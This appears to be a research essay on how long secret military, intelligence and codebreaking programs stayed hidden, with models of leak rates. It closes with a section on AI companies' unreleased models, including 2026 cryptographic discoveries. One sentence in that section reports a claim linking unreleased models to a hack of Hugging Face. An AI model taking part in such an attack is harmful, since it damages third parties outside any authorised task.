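The best-known clue of this kind was a slip in a Pentagon list of planned purchases from February 1985. Among the reconnaissance aircraft was a line called "Aurora", with about $80 million for 1986 and roughly $2.3 billion for 1987. Many aviation writers concluded that the Air Force was building a very fast successor to the SR-71 spy plane. Ben Rich of Lockheed's Skunk Works later wrote that Aurora was a code name for funding connected with the stealth bomber competition. That doesn't quite fit the dates, because Northrop had won the competition in 1981, but no such spy plane has come to light in the four decades since. The list revealed a name and planned spending, but readers had to guess what the money would buy, and many probably guessed wrong.

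Large contracts also change the companies that win them in visible ways. To build the B-2, Northrop took over a recently closed car factory in Pico Rivera, near Los Angeles, and hired thousands of people who needed security clearances. Neighbors can see a full parking lot and new guards, and local engineers notice who is hiring. A publicly traded company must report its revenue, so a big secret contract can show up as sales that its known products don't account for. These signs reveal a program's size and sometimes its location, but they reveal much less about its technology.

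### The B-2 and its price

According to *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026), only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programs at first. Even after Brown's announcement, Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, insisted on keeping the B-2's cost secret. Senator John Glenn, a former astronaut and military pilot, warned him that this was "eroding congressional support for the program".

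In 1986 Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and Bill Dickinson, its senior Republican, wrote to Weinberger on the committee's behalf. They accepted that some programs had to be secret but asked for "the most basic numbers" on the B-2 and on a stealthy cruise missile. Weinberger released some of the figures because he expected to have to eventually. Reporters were also investigating the Pentagon's secret budget, and Tim Weiner won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988 for his articles about it.

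Congress then turned its requests into law. The defense authorization act for 1988 and 1989 kept certain features of the B-2 classified but required the secretary of defense to disclose other information. In 1989 *Time* reported Aspin's estimate that each bomber would cost more than $1 billion. The Air Force had once planned to buy 132 but, according to Collier, ended up with 20, at a total cost of $44.7 billion, or about $2.2 billion each.

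Glenn had argued that secrecy was reducing support for the program, but publishing the price didn't restore it. The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for the bomber, and spreading the development costs over fewer aircraft made each one look even more expensive. Weinberger had rightly expected the figures to cause trouble. But Moscow could learn almost nothing from them about how to detect the aircraft, so the military case for hiding the figures was weak.

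The reporting rules for special access programs came out of the same dispute, and Collier notes that they are still in force. Under section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code, the secretary of defense must send the congressional defense committees a yearly report on how much money the Pentagon wants for such programs. The report must describe each program and give its milestones, past costs and expected costs. The Pentagon can't start a new program until 30 days after notifying the committees. It must also normally give them 14 days' notice before making classified information about a program public. Two days before Brown announced stealth in August 1980, Perry was still urging the House committee to keep it secret.

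The law makes an exception if the secretary decides that reporting on a program would harm national security. The secretary then has to tell only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. These "waived" programs are as closely held as stealth was before the rules existed.

### Chevaline: a billion pounds that Parliament did not see

Britain's Chevaline project shows that high cost does not always force a government to reveal a weapons program. Chevaline upgraded the Polaris missiles on Britain's nuclear submarines so that their warheads could get past the defenses around Moscow. Secret debates about improving Polaris began in the late 1960s, and successive governments hid the resulting project from Parliament and from many of their own Cabinet ministers. Francis Pym, the defense secretary, revealed it to the House of Commons on January 24, 1980, and put the total cost at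 about £1 billion.

Parliament learned little more at the time. A week later, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of its debates, a member asked how much the government had spent each year since 1970. Pym said development was nearly complete and spending was past its peak, but he refused to give yearly figures because they would hint at the timetable. Hansard records that in May a defense minister told the House of Lords the money came from Vote 2 of the defense estimates. He too refused to give a breakdown, saying it could reveal the phasing and scope of the work. A later answer in Hansard raised the estimate to about £1.03 billion.

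Chevaline's total cost was large, but £1 billion spread evenly over the 1970s comes to £100 million a year, which the government could hide under a broad budget heading. The program also used existing missiles and submarines, so there was no new fleet or base for outsiders to notice. British ministers faced no equivalent of the American committees that examine and amend individual lines of the defense budget. Much of the spending took place under Labour governments, which had political reasons to keep quiet because their party was deeply divided over nuclear weapons.

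When Pym spoke, his Conservative government had been in office for less than nine months and had little to lose by exposing what its predecessors had done. Britain had already spent most of the money, so members of Parliament had lost their best chance to object. Chevaline entered service in 1982. Two decades after Pym's announcement, according to *Britain and the Chevaline Project*, its story was still largely unknown outside a small group of politicians, officials and scientists.

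### Why supervisors may prefer not to know

Secrecy can also keep information from the officials who are supposed to supervise a program. In the 1980 hearings, Admiral Daniel Murphy, the senior official responsible for protecting the Pentagon's secrets, admitted he had no list of what was classified.

A manager might choose not to look into a secret project even when looking is easy. Joseph and Poznansky show why with a model of secret research that helps explain how the CORONA satellite got started. In their model, whoever authorizes a controversial step takes most of the blame for it, while a colleague who did not authorize it takes less.

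Suppose a pilot study has a 20 percent chance of showing that an idea is promising, and a promising idea would be worth 10 points to both the researcher and the manager. Whoever authorizes the study loses 1.5 points in blame, and whoever authorizes the finished product loses 4. Anyone who did not authorize a step loses a fifth as much for it. The numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions.

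| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The manager openly approves the study | 0.2 × (10 − 4) − 1.5 | −0.3 |
| The researcher does the study in secret | 0.2 × (10 − 0.8) − 1.5 | +0.34 |
| The manager lets this happen without asking | 0.2 × (10 − 4) − 0.3 | +0.9 |

The researcher doesn't ask for permission because the manager would refuse. If the manager investigated, the sensible choice would be to stop the study, and stopping is worth zero. Not knowing is worth 0.9, so the manager doesn't investigate, even though investigating would be free and reveal everything. Hiring a more loyal researcher would not solve the problem, because the two already want exactly the same things and face the same costs.

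MKULTRA, the CIA's mind control program, fits this pattern. The agency's director, Allen Dulles, gave the chemist Sidney Gottlieb $300,000 without the usual financial controls. Gottlieb's team secretly gave LSD to people who had not agreed to take it. One of them, an Army employee named Frank Olson, reportedly jumped to his death from a hotel window nine days later. Dulles criticized Gottlieb's judgment in a letter, but investigators did not investigate the rest of the program. Years later, a lawsuit over the drugging could proceed against Gottlieb, but not against his superior Richard Helms, whom nobody had accused of direct involvement.

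The evidence about motives is indirect. Gottlieb never explained why he withheld the worst details from his managers, and he destroyed the files on Helms's orders. Dulles may also have avoided the details out of ordinary caution about security. But, as the model predicts, several CIA managers later said they would have stopped the program if they had known its full extent.

Better monitoring tools would not help if supervisors benefit from leaving them unused. Punishing people for not asking is more promising. If a manager who had not asked bore nine-tenths of the blame for the study instead of a fifth, not knowing would be worth −0.15, and the manager would do better to investigate. The researcher would also bear nine-tenths of the blame for the finished product, so they would expect to lose 0.22 and would not start the study.

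Legislators might not want such a rule. Joseph and Poznansky argue that Congress may tolerate some abuse because it wants the breakthroughs that secret research can produce, and because telling more supervisors increases the risk that a rival will find out. In 2001 an official of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, said the office had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s.

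The model describes public agencies. It would apply to a company only if its managers could also escape blame by not knowing what their subordinates were doing, and private firms tend to worry more about financial liability than about political embarrassment. Where the model does apply, even an honest report to an outside overseer may be incomplete. The secretary of defense can tell Congress only about the special access programs that subordinates have disclosed, and they have the most reason to leave out the most controversial work.

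## What ended secrecy most often, and can its duration be predicted?

The public usually learned of a secret program when a government chose to announce it or when an insider or journalist revealed it. Rival governments and other outsiders learned most often through espionage. Among 26 programs with usable dates, the median time until the public knew was six years, but it ranged from one year to 50. Nobody has yet published a formula that reliably predicts how long a new program will stay secret from the public.

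### The cases side by side

The first table counts years from each program's start or, where there is an asterisk, from its first flight, launch or known use. The first outsider is usually a rival government, but it was the United States for Dimona and university researchers for two codebreaking secrets. A dash means no reliable date exists. "Use" means operational use.

| Program | First outsider knew | Public knew | Acknowledged |
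|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0, espionage | 3, use | 3 |
| Soviet bomb | 4 at most | 7, outside detection | 7 |
| Dimona reactor | 5 | 5, leak | 5 (bombs never) |
| Chevaline | – | 10, acknowledgement | 10 |
| Biopreparat | 16, espionage | 19 at most, acknowledgement | 19 |
| South Africa's bomb program | 3, outside detection | 3, outside detection | 19 |
| Iraq's enrichment plants | 9, outside detection | 9, outside detection | 9 |
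| Natanz | 1 | 2, leak | 3 |
| Syria's reactor | 6, espionage | 6, espionage | Never under Assad |
| Fordow | Under 3, outside detection | 3, outside detection | 3 |
| Yongbyon centrifuge plant | – | 1.5, acknowledgement | 1.5 |
| U-2 | 1.5, use | 5.5, use | 5.5 |
| A-12 | – | 4.5, acknowledgement (misleading) | 48 |
| F-117 | 7.5 at most, leak | 7.5, leak | 10 |
| Tacit Blue* | – | 14, acknowledgement | 14 |
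| Bird of Prey* | – | 6, acknowledgement | 6 |
| F-47 demonstrators* | – | 1, acknowledgement | 1 |
| RQ-170 drone | – | Unknown, use | Unknown |
| Modified Black Hawk | – | Unknown, accident | Unknown |
| CORONA | 4 at most, use | 9 at most, leak | 37 |
| National Reconnaissance Office | – | 9.5, leak | 31 |
| KH-11* | 1, espionage | 2, espionage | – |
| Reading Enigma | 10 at most, espionage | 42, leak | – |
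| GCHQ's public-key cryptography | 6.5, rediscovery | 28, acknowledgement | 28 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 14, rediscovery | 16, rediscovery | 18 (by IBM) |
| Crypto AG | 23 at most | 50, leak | – |
| Stuxnet* | 2.5, use | 2.5, use | Never |
| EternalBlue* | 5, espionage | 5, espionage | – |

Adding up the causes gives a different ranking for each audience.

| Immediate cause | Told the first outsider | Told the public |
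|---|---|---|
| Deliberate acknowledgement | 0 | 8 |
| Leak | 1 | 7 |
| Operational use | 3 | 4 |
| Outside detection | 3 | 4 |
| Espionage | 6 | 3 |
| Independent rediscovery | 2 | 1 |
| Accident | 0 | 1 |
| Budget trail | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 13 | 0 |

Some of these labels are debatable. The leaks include a former officer's book about Enigma, an exile group's press conference about Natanz and President Johnson's remark about space photography. Biopreparat counts as a deliberate acknowledgement because Yeltsin admitted to it, although a defector had exposed the program to Britain more than two years earlier. Reclassifying it as espionage would tie acknowledgements and leaks at seven, so their order means little.

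Money never appears as the immediate cause, but it often helped, as it did with the A-12.

There is at least a rough date for when an outsider first learned about 19 of the programs. In 12 of these, the outsider knew most of a year or more before the public did. In the other seven, the outsider and the public apparently found out within months of each other.

### How long each type lasted

| Type | Programs with a public date | Median years, first outsider | Median years, public | Median years, acknowledged |
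|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and biological | 11 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Aircraft | 6 | Too few | 6 | 8 |
| Satellites and their agency | 3 | Too few | 9 | 39 |
| Codebreaking | 4 | 12 | 35 | Too few |
| Cyber weapons | 2 | Too few | Too few | Too few |
| All | 26 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

The acknowledgement column also includes GRAB, GAMBIT, HEXAGON and JUMPSEAT, four satellites for which only the declassification date is firm. The governments responsible for Syria's reactor and Stuxnet never admitted to them, so the secrecy of both is counted as lasting longer than the median.

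Codebreaking programs stayed secret from the public seven times as long as nuclear programs, perhaps because codebreaking gives off no heat, needs no test site and involves no aircraft that radar could detect. Four codebreaking cases are too few to establish a ratio, but even the shortest stayed secret for 16 years, longer than all but one of the nuclear and biological programs.

### Why the sample misleads

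The table cannot include programs that are still hidden, so its medians are biased toward secrets that ended sooner. If 13 more programs existed, one for every two in the table, and each had stayed hidden for more than 10 years, the median time until the public knew would rise from 6 years to 10. With 26 such programs, the median could be anything above 10 years, depending on how long they had stayed hidden.

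Leaving out programs that are still secret distorts the median duration of secrecy, even when someone knows those programs exist. Suppose a ministry has started five secret programs. The public found out about three of them, after 2, 4 and 10 years. The other two are still secret after 3 and 6 years.

The median of the three finished cases is 4 years. Adding the two unfinished ones as if they had ended at 3 and 6 years also gives 4. Both answers are too low, because those two secrets will last longer than they have so far. The usual remedy is to work out, at each exposure, what share of the programs still under observation survived it:

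- In year 2, one of five programs comes to light, so 80 percent survive.
- By year 4, the program that is only 3 years old has dropped out of the count. One of the remaining three comes to light, which leaves two-thirds of 80 percent, or 53 percent.
- In year 10, the only program still under observation comes to light, and survival falls to zero.

Survival first drops below half in year 10, so the estimated median is 10 years instead of 4. An estimate from five cases is very uncertain, but the direction of the correction is right. The ministry can make this correction because it has a complete list of its own programs. Outsiders rarely have such a list, which is why the private stockpile of software exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied was such valuable data.

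Fame also distorts the record, because historians write about programs that were huge or ended dramatically, such as the atomic bomb and the U-2. They are unlikely to write a book about an ordinary radar component that stayed classified for 12 years and then became obsolete. Big programs have more people who can talk and more buildings to photograph, so overrepresenting them probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they usually are.

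Undetected espionage, by contrast, makes secrets seem to have lasted longer than they did. The Manhattan Project's internal history concluded in 1944 that no substantial amount of information had got out, although Soviet spies had been reporting on the bomb since 1941. Anyone relying on that history would have overestimated how long the secret had been kept from Moscow. Nine programs in the table have no date for the first outsider to learn of them, and some of the other dates are only the earliest that anyone has proved. The times in the public column are therefore probably too short, while those in the outsider column could be too short or too long.

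### What officials expected

The Pentagon's head of research asked a panel of scientists how long classified information could stay unknown to potential enemies. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the panel, which included Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. In its report, Defense Science Board (1970), the panel guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for "perhaps five years" on average. For vital information, it advised against relying on secrecy for more than one year.

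The report recommends a time limit of one to five years for classifying a document, though people sometimes cite this range as an estimate of how long secrecy lasts.

The panel offered examples instead of data, noting that Britain and China had developed hydrogen bombs without long delays despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. It also claimed that nobody had ever hidden a truly important discovery, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can work. Its members wanted to cut the volume of classified technical information by as much as 90 percent, so they had some reason to emphasize how quickly secrecy fails.

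The panel's five-year guess matches the median in the outsider column. Nine of the 19 outsiders learned the secret sooner, two at about five years, and eight later. The match is partly luck, given how the cases were selected. The one-year figure is too pessimistic as a forecast, since only three of the 19 secrets reached an outsider within about a year, but the panel meant it as a planning rule for information whose loss would be disastrous.

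There was already evidence against the claim about important discoveries. Six months before the panel reported, James Ellis had written a classified proof that public-key cryptography was possible, and GCHQ and its allies kept the idea to themselves until 1976.

Arvin Quist, who wrote the classification handbook that FAS keeps online, thought that setting a single duration for all secrets was the wrong approach. A secret about a military operation loses most of its value once the operation is over. A new weapon needs protection mainly while it is in development, so an official can mark some of its documents to be declassified when it is deployed. Scientific and technical secrets last until somebody else makes the same discovery. How soon that happens depends on how fast the field is moving and how much rivals spend on it, and officials can seldom set a date in advance. Some conventional weapon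 technologies become obsolete in about five years, according to the handbook, far sooner than nuclear weapon design.

The cases mostly support this distinction, except that deployment exposes a weapon only if the other side can see it. Soviet radar tracked the U-2 on its first flight over the country, but Stuxnet was in use for at least two and a half years and EternalBlue for about five before outsiders discovered them. The F-117 was operational for five years before the Pentagon acknowledged it, because it flew at night over Nevada.

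### Counting the people who know

Quist also suggested basing a secret's expected life on the number of people who know it. FAS's *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to the same handbook, estimates that about one cleared person in 100,000 deliberately gives secrets to a foreign government. It does not state the period this rate covers, and it warns that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

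The Manhattan Project provides a rough check on the expected number of spies. Its peak workforce of 129,000 implies about one, and the 485,000 people Wellerstein estimates worked on it over the whole war imply about five. Historians have identified at least five, so the expected number is roughly the right order of magnitude. However, a simple headcount ignores that several of those spies worked where the best secrets were.

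The appendix also calculates how much separating colleagues reduces the number of pairs who might discuss their work within earshot of a stranger. A thousand people in one town form 499,500 such pairs, while ten isolated groups of 100 form 49,500, about a tenth as many. Quist thought that officials might eventually review a secret for declassification once a set number of people had learned it, but he considered the estimates too uncertain to set the date on their own.

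### Grimes's formula

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes built a similar idea into a formula that includes time. He wanted to know how long the people involved in an alleged conspiracy could have kept it secret. If NASA had faked the moon landings, for example, thousands of people would have had to keep quiet.

Suppose *N* people share a secret, and each has a chance *p* of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by mistake. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes uses this as the yearly exposure rate. The chance that the secret has come out by year *t* is then:

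*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

Estimating *p* is the hard part. Grimes used three American scandals and assumed that each one's chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time it became public.

| Scandal | People | Years until exposure | *p* per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
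| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

For PRISM, a 50 percent chance of a leak over six years implies a yearly rate of 0.69/6, or about 11.6 percent. Divided among 30,000 people, that is roughly four in a million per person per year.

The headcounts are guesses that Grimes deliberately set high, because a larger *N* makes each person seem less likely to leak. The first is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing of PRISM. The second is the present-day officer corps of the US Public Health Service. The third is the FBI's modern forensic staff, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis in question. Grimes then used the lowest of the three results.

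Even so, large conspiracies soon fail in the model. A moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95 percent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. For the risk of exposure to stay below 5 percent, at most 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years, and at most 251 for fifty.

### Testing it on two wartime secrets

The Manhattan Project had about 129,000 people at its peak and stayed hidden from the public for three years. If *p*, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, is 4.09 in a million, the project's yearly exposure rate is 41 percent and its chance of exposure within three years is 71 percent. Bletchley Park had nearly 10,000 people in 1945, and most of the world did not hear about its work until 1974. With the same *p*, its yearly exposure rate is 4 percent and its chance of exposure within those 29 years is 69 percent.

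Both secrets held, although the formula gave each a little less than one chance in three of doing so. Two such results don't refute the formula, especially since anyone can make it look bad by choosing famously well-kept secrets. The results also cover only secrecy from the public, since Moscow had spies inside both projects.

The result depends on who counts as a keeper of the secret. Most Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were making. Counting only the 2,000 or so people at Los Alamos lowers the chance of exposure from 71 percent to about 2 percent, but this is inconsistent, because *p* was estimated from everyone at the institutions involved, including employees who did not know the secret. If only 300 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, *p* would be about 100 times higher, and the chance for Los Alamos would be 81 percent. Nobody has published a count of the people who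 knew in any of the three scandals, so we can't tell from the formula which answer is right.

### A ceiling that should not be there

The formula has a mathematical flaw that matters for very large groups. It uses a probability as the yearly rate of exposure, so the rate cannot exceed one, however many people share the secret. Even if all eight billion people on Earth knew the secret, the formula would give it a 37 percent chance of lasting a year, and the chance of exposure would take three years to reach 95 percent.

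The ceiling also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. The moon hoax reaches a 95 percent chance of exposure after 3.7 years if the model counts in years, but after 1.8 years if it counts in weeks, with *p* divided by 52. Using *N* times *p* as the yearly rate is simpler and avoids the problem. This raises the Manhattan Project's figure from 71 to 79 percent but leaves Bletchley Park's at 69, so the flaw barely affects groups of 10,000 or fewer.

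Grimes's follow-up paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), kept the same expression for the rate.

Readers found a different error within days of the original paper's publication. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that some of the curves for shrinking groups went down over time, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes had used the group's size at the end of the period for the whole period. He agreed and fixed the equation in *Correction* (Grimes, 2016). The error did not affect calculations for groups of constant size, including the two tests above.

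### The argument from loose lips

Philosophers have raised deeper objections. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) calls the general idea the "argument from loose lips": a big conspiracy would have leaked by now, so one that hasn't probably doesn't exist. The most damaging objection is that *p* comes from three scandals that all came to light. People in conspiracies that are never exposed may be more discreet, choose their confidants better or face harsher punishment for talking. Adding more exposed cases would not remove this bias.

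Grimes had already conceded that relying on exposed cases might make *p* too high, but he thought his inflated headcounts more than offset this. He also noted that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. His argument that *p* is too low overall is reasonable, but nobody knows how large either error is. The journal's handling editor replied to the critics that three estimates were better than none.

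One of the three may be wrong. The Tuskegee study ran for 40 years, from 1932 to 1972, but Grimes counted only the 25 years after penicillin became available, reasoning that the study was not unethical before then. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the doctors had deceived the men from the start, and that the ethics are irrelevant to how long people can keep quiet. Using 40 years lowers *p* to 2.6 in a million, well below the figure Grimes presented as most favorable to conspirators. The chance of exposure then falls to 58 percent for the Manhattan Project and 53 percent for Bletchley Park.

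Tuskegee is an odd model for a secret because the researchers published their results in medical journals. Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, adds that no conspirator confessed in any of the three scandals. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst each discovered what others were doing and reported it. Hagen thinks this goes slightly too far, since all three worked for or with the institutions concerned and were well placed to find out. The distinction matters for a weapons program because the risk comes from everyone who could discover the secret, including people who were never supposed to know it.

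The formula also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, but Hagen lists several that were not. In 2006, AT&T technician Mark Klein described the NSA's access to the company's network, and two NSA employees also raised alarms, years before Snowden produced documents that were hard to dismiss. A group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial denouncing the Tuskegee study to two leading newspapers, and nothing happened. The Manhattan Project stayed secret even after a newspaper column named both Los Alamos and Oppenheimer. Secrets usually end when outsiders get evidence they can check, such as a photograph, a wreck or documents.

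Ross also disputes the assumption that each person's silence is independent of everyone else's and of their own past behavior. Superiors can threaten a whole group into keeping quiet. Someone who has kept a secret for 20 years is also more likely to keep it for another 20 years than someone who learned it last week. If that is right, the exposure rate falls as a secret ages.

The average exposure rate would fall even if no individual secret became safer, because the secrets most likely to be exposed tend to come out first. Suppose half of all secrets have a 30 percent chance of exposure each year and the other half have a 3 percent chance. In the first year the average is 16.5 percent. After five years, most of the high-risk secrets have been exposed, and the average for the rest is about 7 percent. A secret that has already lasted a decade is therefore more likely than a new one to last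 another year, whereas a formula with a constant rate would give both the same chance.

### What a headcount leaves out

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, harshly criticizes the data but accepts the conclusion that a secret shared by very many people is very hard to keep. The problem is with small groups. By Ross's calculation, a secret shared by 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure.

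The formula can give such an answer because it covers only insiders. In the table, leaks and espionage account for 10 of the 28 routes by which the public found out. The other 18 were announcements, visible use, outside detection, a crash and a rediscovery, and most of these depended little on how many people can keep quiet.

Predictions based on how many people know a secret can be badly wrong, as differential cryptanalysis shows. Even if 1,000 people at IBM and the NSA had known about the technique, the formula would give only a 6 percent chance of exposure over 16 years, but two outsiders discovered it independently.

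## How long have AI companies kept new capabilities secret so far?

In the cases with usable dates, outsiders learned of a new AI capability about one to five months after it first existed inside a company. The median for the government programs was six years, but most of those periods are measured from a program's first funding. AI companies seldom say when they began work on a model, so the earliest available date is usually the end of training or the first internal use, which is closer to an aircraft's first flight. A capability can also exist before anyone notices it, because developers find out what a model can do by testing it.

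A model is unreleased if outsiders can't use it, and secret if they don't know that it exists or what it can do. Several of the most powerful models of 2026 were unreleased, but their makers discussed them openly.

| Capability | Inside the company by | First credible public report | Company's announcement | Released to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | February 1, 2023 | March 14, 2023 | March 14, 2023 |
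| OpenAI's first reasoning model | November 2023 (early version) | November 22, 2023 | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | March 26, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | No, selected organizations only |
| OpenAI's mathematics model of October 2026 | Unknown | October 6, 2026 | October 6, 2026 | No |
| Research version of Claude | Unknown | November 20, 2026 | November 20, 2026 | No |
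| Weaknesses in encryption | Probably October 2026 or earlier | December 2, 2026 | December 5, 2026 | No, methods withheld |

### GPT-4 and the first reasoning model

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the system card it published with the model, and spent the next several months testing it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had early access, and more than 50 outside experts helped look for dangerous behavior. On February 1, 2023, the news site Semafor reported that Microsoft was about to add GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. Microsoft opened the new Bing to some users a week later without naming the model. On March 14, when OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that those users had been talking to it for five weeks.

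GPT-4's existence stayed secret for about five months and its measured performance for seven. Its design stayed secret for longer, because OpenAI's technical report left out the model's size, training data and hardware.

The first reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before answering, became known through a leak before its release. On November 22, 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a project called Q*, which could solve grade-school math problems. Reuters could not verify what the system could do. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to discuss the "unfortunate leak". OpenAI released the model, o1-preview, in September 2024. For almost ten months, the public knew that the project existed but not how well it worked.

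### Claude Mythos Preview: found in an unlocked folder

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. On March 26, *Fortune* reported that the company had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them, including a draft announcement of the model. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

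Anthropic officially announced the model on April 7. Its existence had stayed secret for 30 days after its first internal use, until it accidentally leaked. Anthropic was already preparing to publish, so without the leak the secret might have lasted only 42 days.

### Unreleased models that everyone knew about

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. It said it would not release a model that strong for months. Google DeepMind announced the same result for one of its models two days later.

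The same happened on a larger scale in October 2026, when OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some of the world's leading cryptographers were worried. Modern encryption depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, and a model that can solve hundreds of open problems might also find a way to solve some of the ones that protect encrypted data. Like Flerov in 1942, the cryptographers had no inside source, but they could study the results OpenAI had published, while Flerov had to reason from missing papers.

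In November, *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than anything they had released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some thought training should stop. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

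These models were barely secret by then, since their power was, as Mills points out, "already on public display". An unreleased version of Claude had helped a mathematician at Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. She also attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. Like the crash of a secret aircraft, such an incident shows evidence of the capability to people who never agreed to protect it.

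Publicity helps AI companies in ways it would not have helped the Air Force when it was flying the F-117 by night. A published mathematical proof attracts customers, investors and researchers, and usually reveals little about how to train the model that found it. The companies have tried hardest to keep results secret when publishing them would itself be dangerous.

### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

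On December 2, 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had told it about new discoveries affecting the security of some encryption already in use. The announcement came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the White House's national cyber director and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The agencies said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer encryption methods are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of the encryption in use now.

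In a joint statement three days later (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately since the summer with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models. The companies reported unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

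A real weakness can be impractical to exploit. Differential cryptanalysis, for example, was a valid attack on the full DES cipher but needed too many chosen messages to be practical. The 2026 discoveries may similarly make some attack much easier than anyone had thought but still impractical.

The NSA asked the companies to stop their AI code-breaking research. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story reprinted by *The Jerusalem Post*, cites anonymous sources who said that all three had paused it. Anthropic's had been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that, according to the *New York Times*, the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with the agency.

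### How the secret came out

The secret began to leak a few days before the official warning. Simons (2026) noted in *US govt and AI companies just sounded the alarm on security systems* that rumors were already circulating that AI had cracked internet security. On November 30, The Information reported in *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Such an instruction has to reach everyone who might otherwise do the work, and they learn from it roughly where the danger lies.

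More disclosures followed almost daily. On December 3 the *Financial Times* named OpenAI and Anthropic as the source of the discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) says the joint statement of December 5 confirmed this. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected.

If the government first heard about the work between late June and late September, the public learned of it between ten weeks and a little over five months later. That is how long the progress was hidden, but the particular weaknesses may have been discovered more recently. The pause at Anthropic suggests that something serious had been found by October, which would make the discoveries at least a month old when the agencies announced them. Outsiders can't narrow these estimates because the companies are withholding the exact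 dates.

### What is still hidden, and who knows it

| Audience | What it knows | Since when |
|---|---|---|
| Some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses and how the models found them | "Recent months" |
| NSA | The weaknesses the companies reported | Soon after discovery |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | That the discovery is new, valid and affects algorithms in use | By December 3, 2026 |
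| The public | That such weaknesses exist, and who found them | December 2–5, 2026 |
| Rival governments | Unknown | Unknown |

The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the agency that hid its invention of public-key cryptography for 28 years. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it had learned of a new encryption threat from the United States through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He said questions about who had discovered the threat and why the details were secret were "for NSA". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

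Public statements give some clues about which algorithms are affected. The companies say that post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Those standards replace public-key methods such as RSA, so the affected algorithms are probably of that type. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several methods that it never approved for sensitive government systems, including some that protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies. But Matishak and Martin note that the agency does not call any of them broken, and it suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch. It would be unlikely to recommend that if it thought anyone could soon break RSA keys of that size, though it might word its advice to avoid revealing the real weakness.

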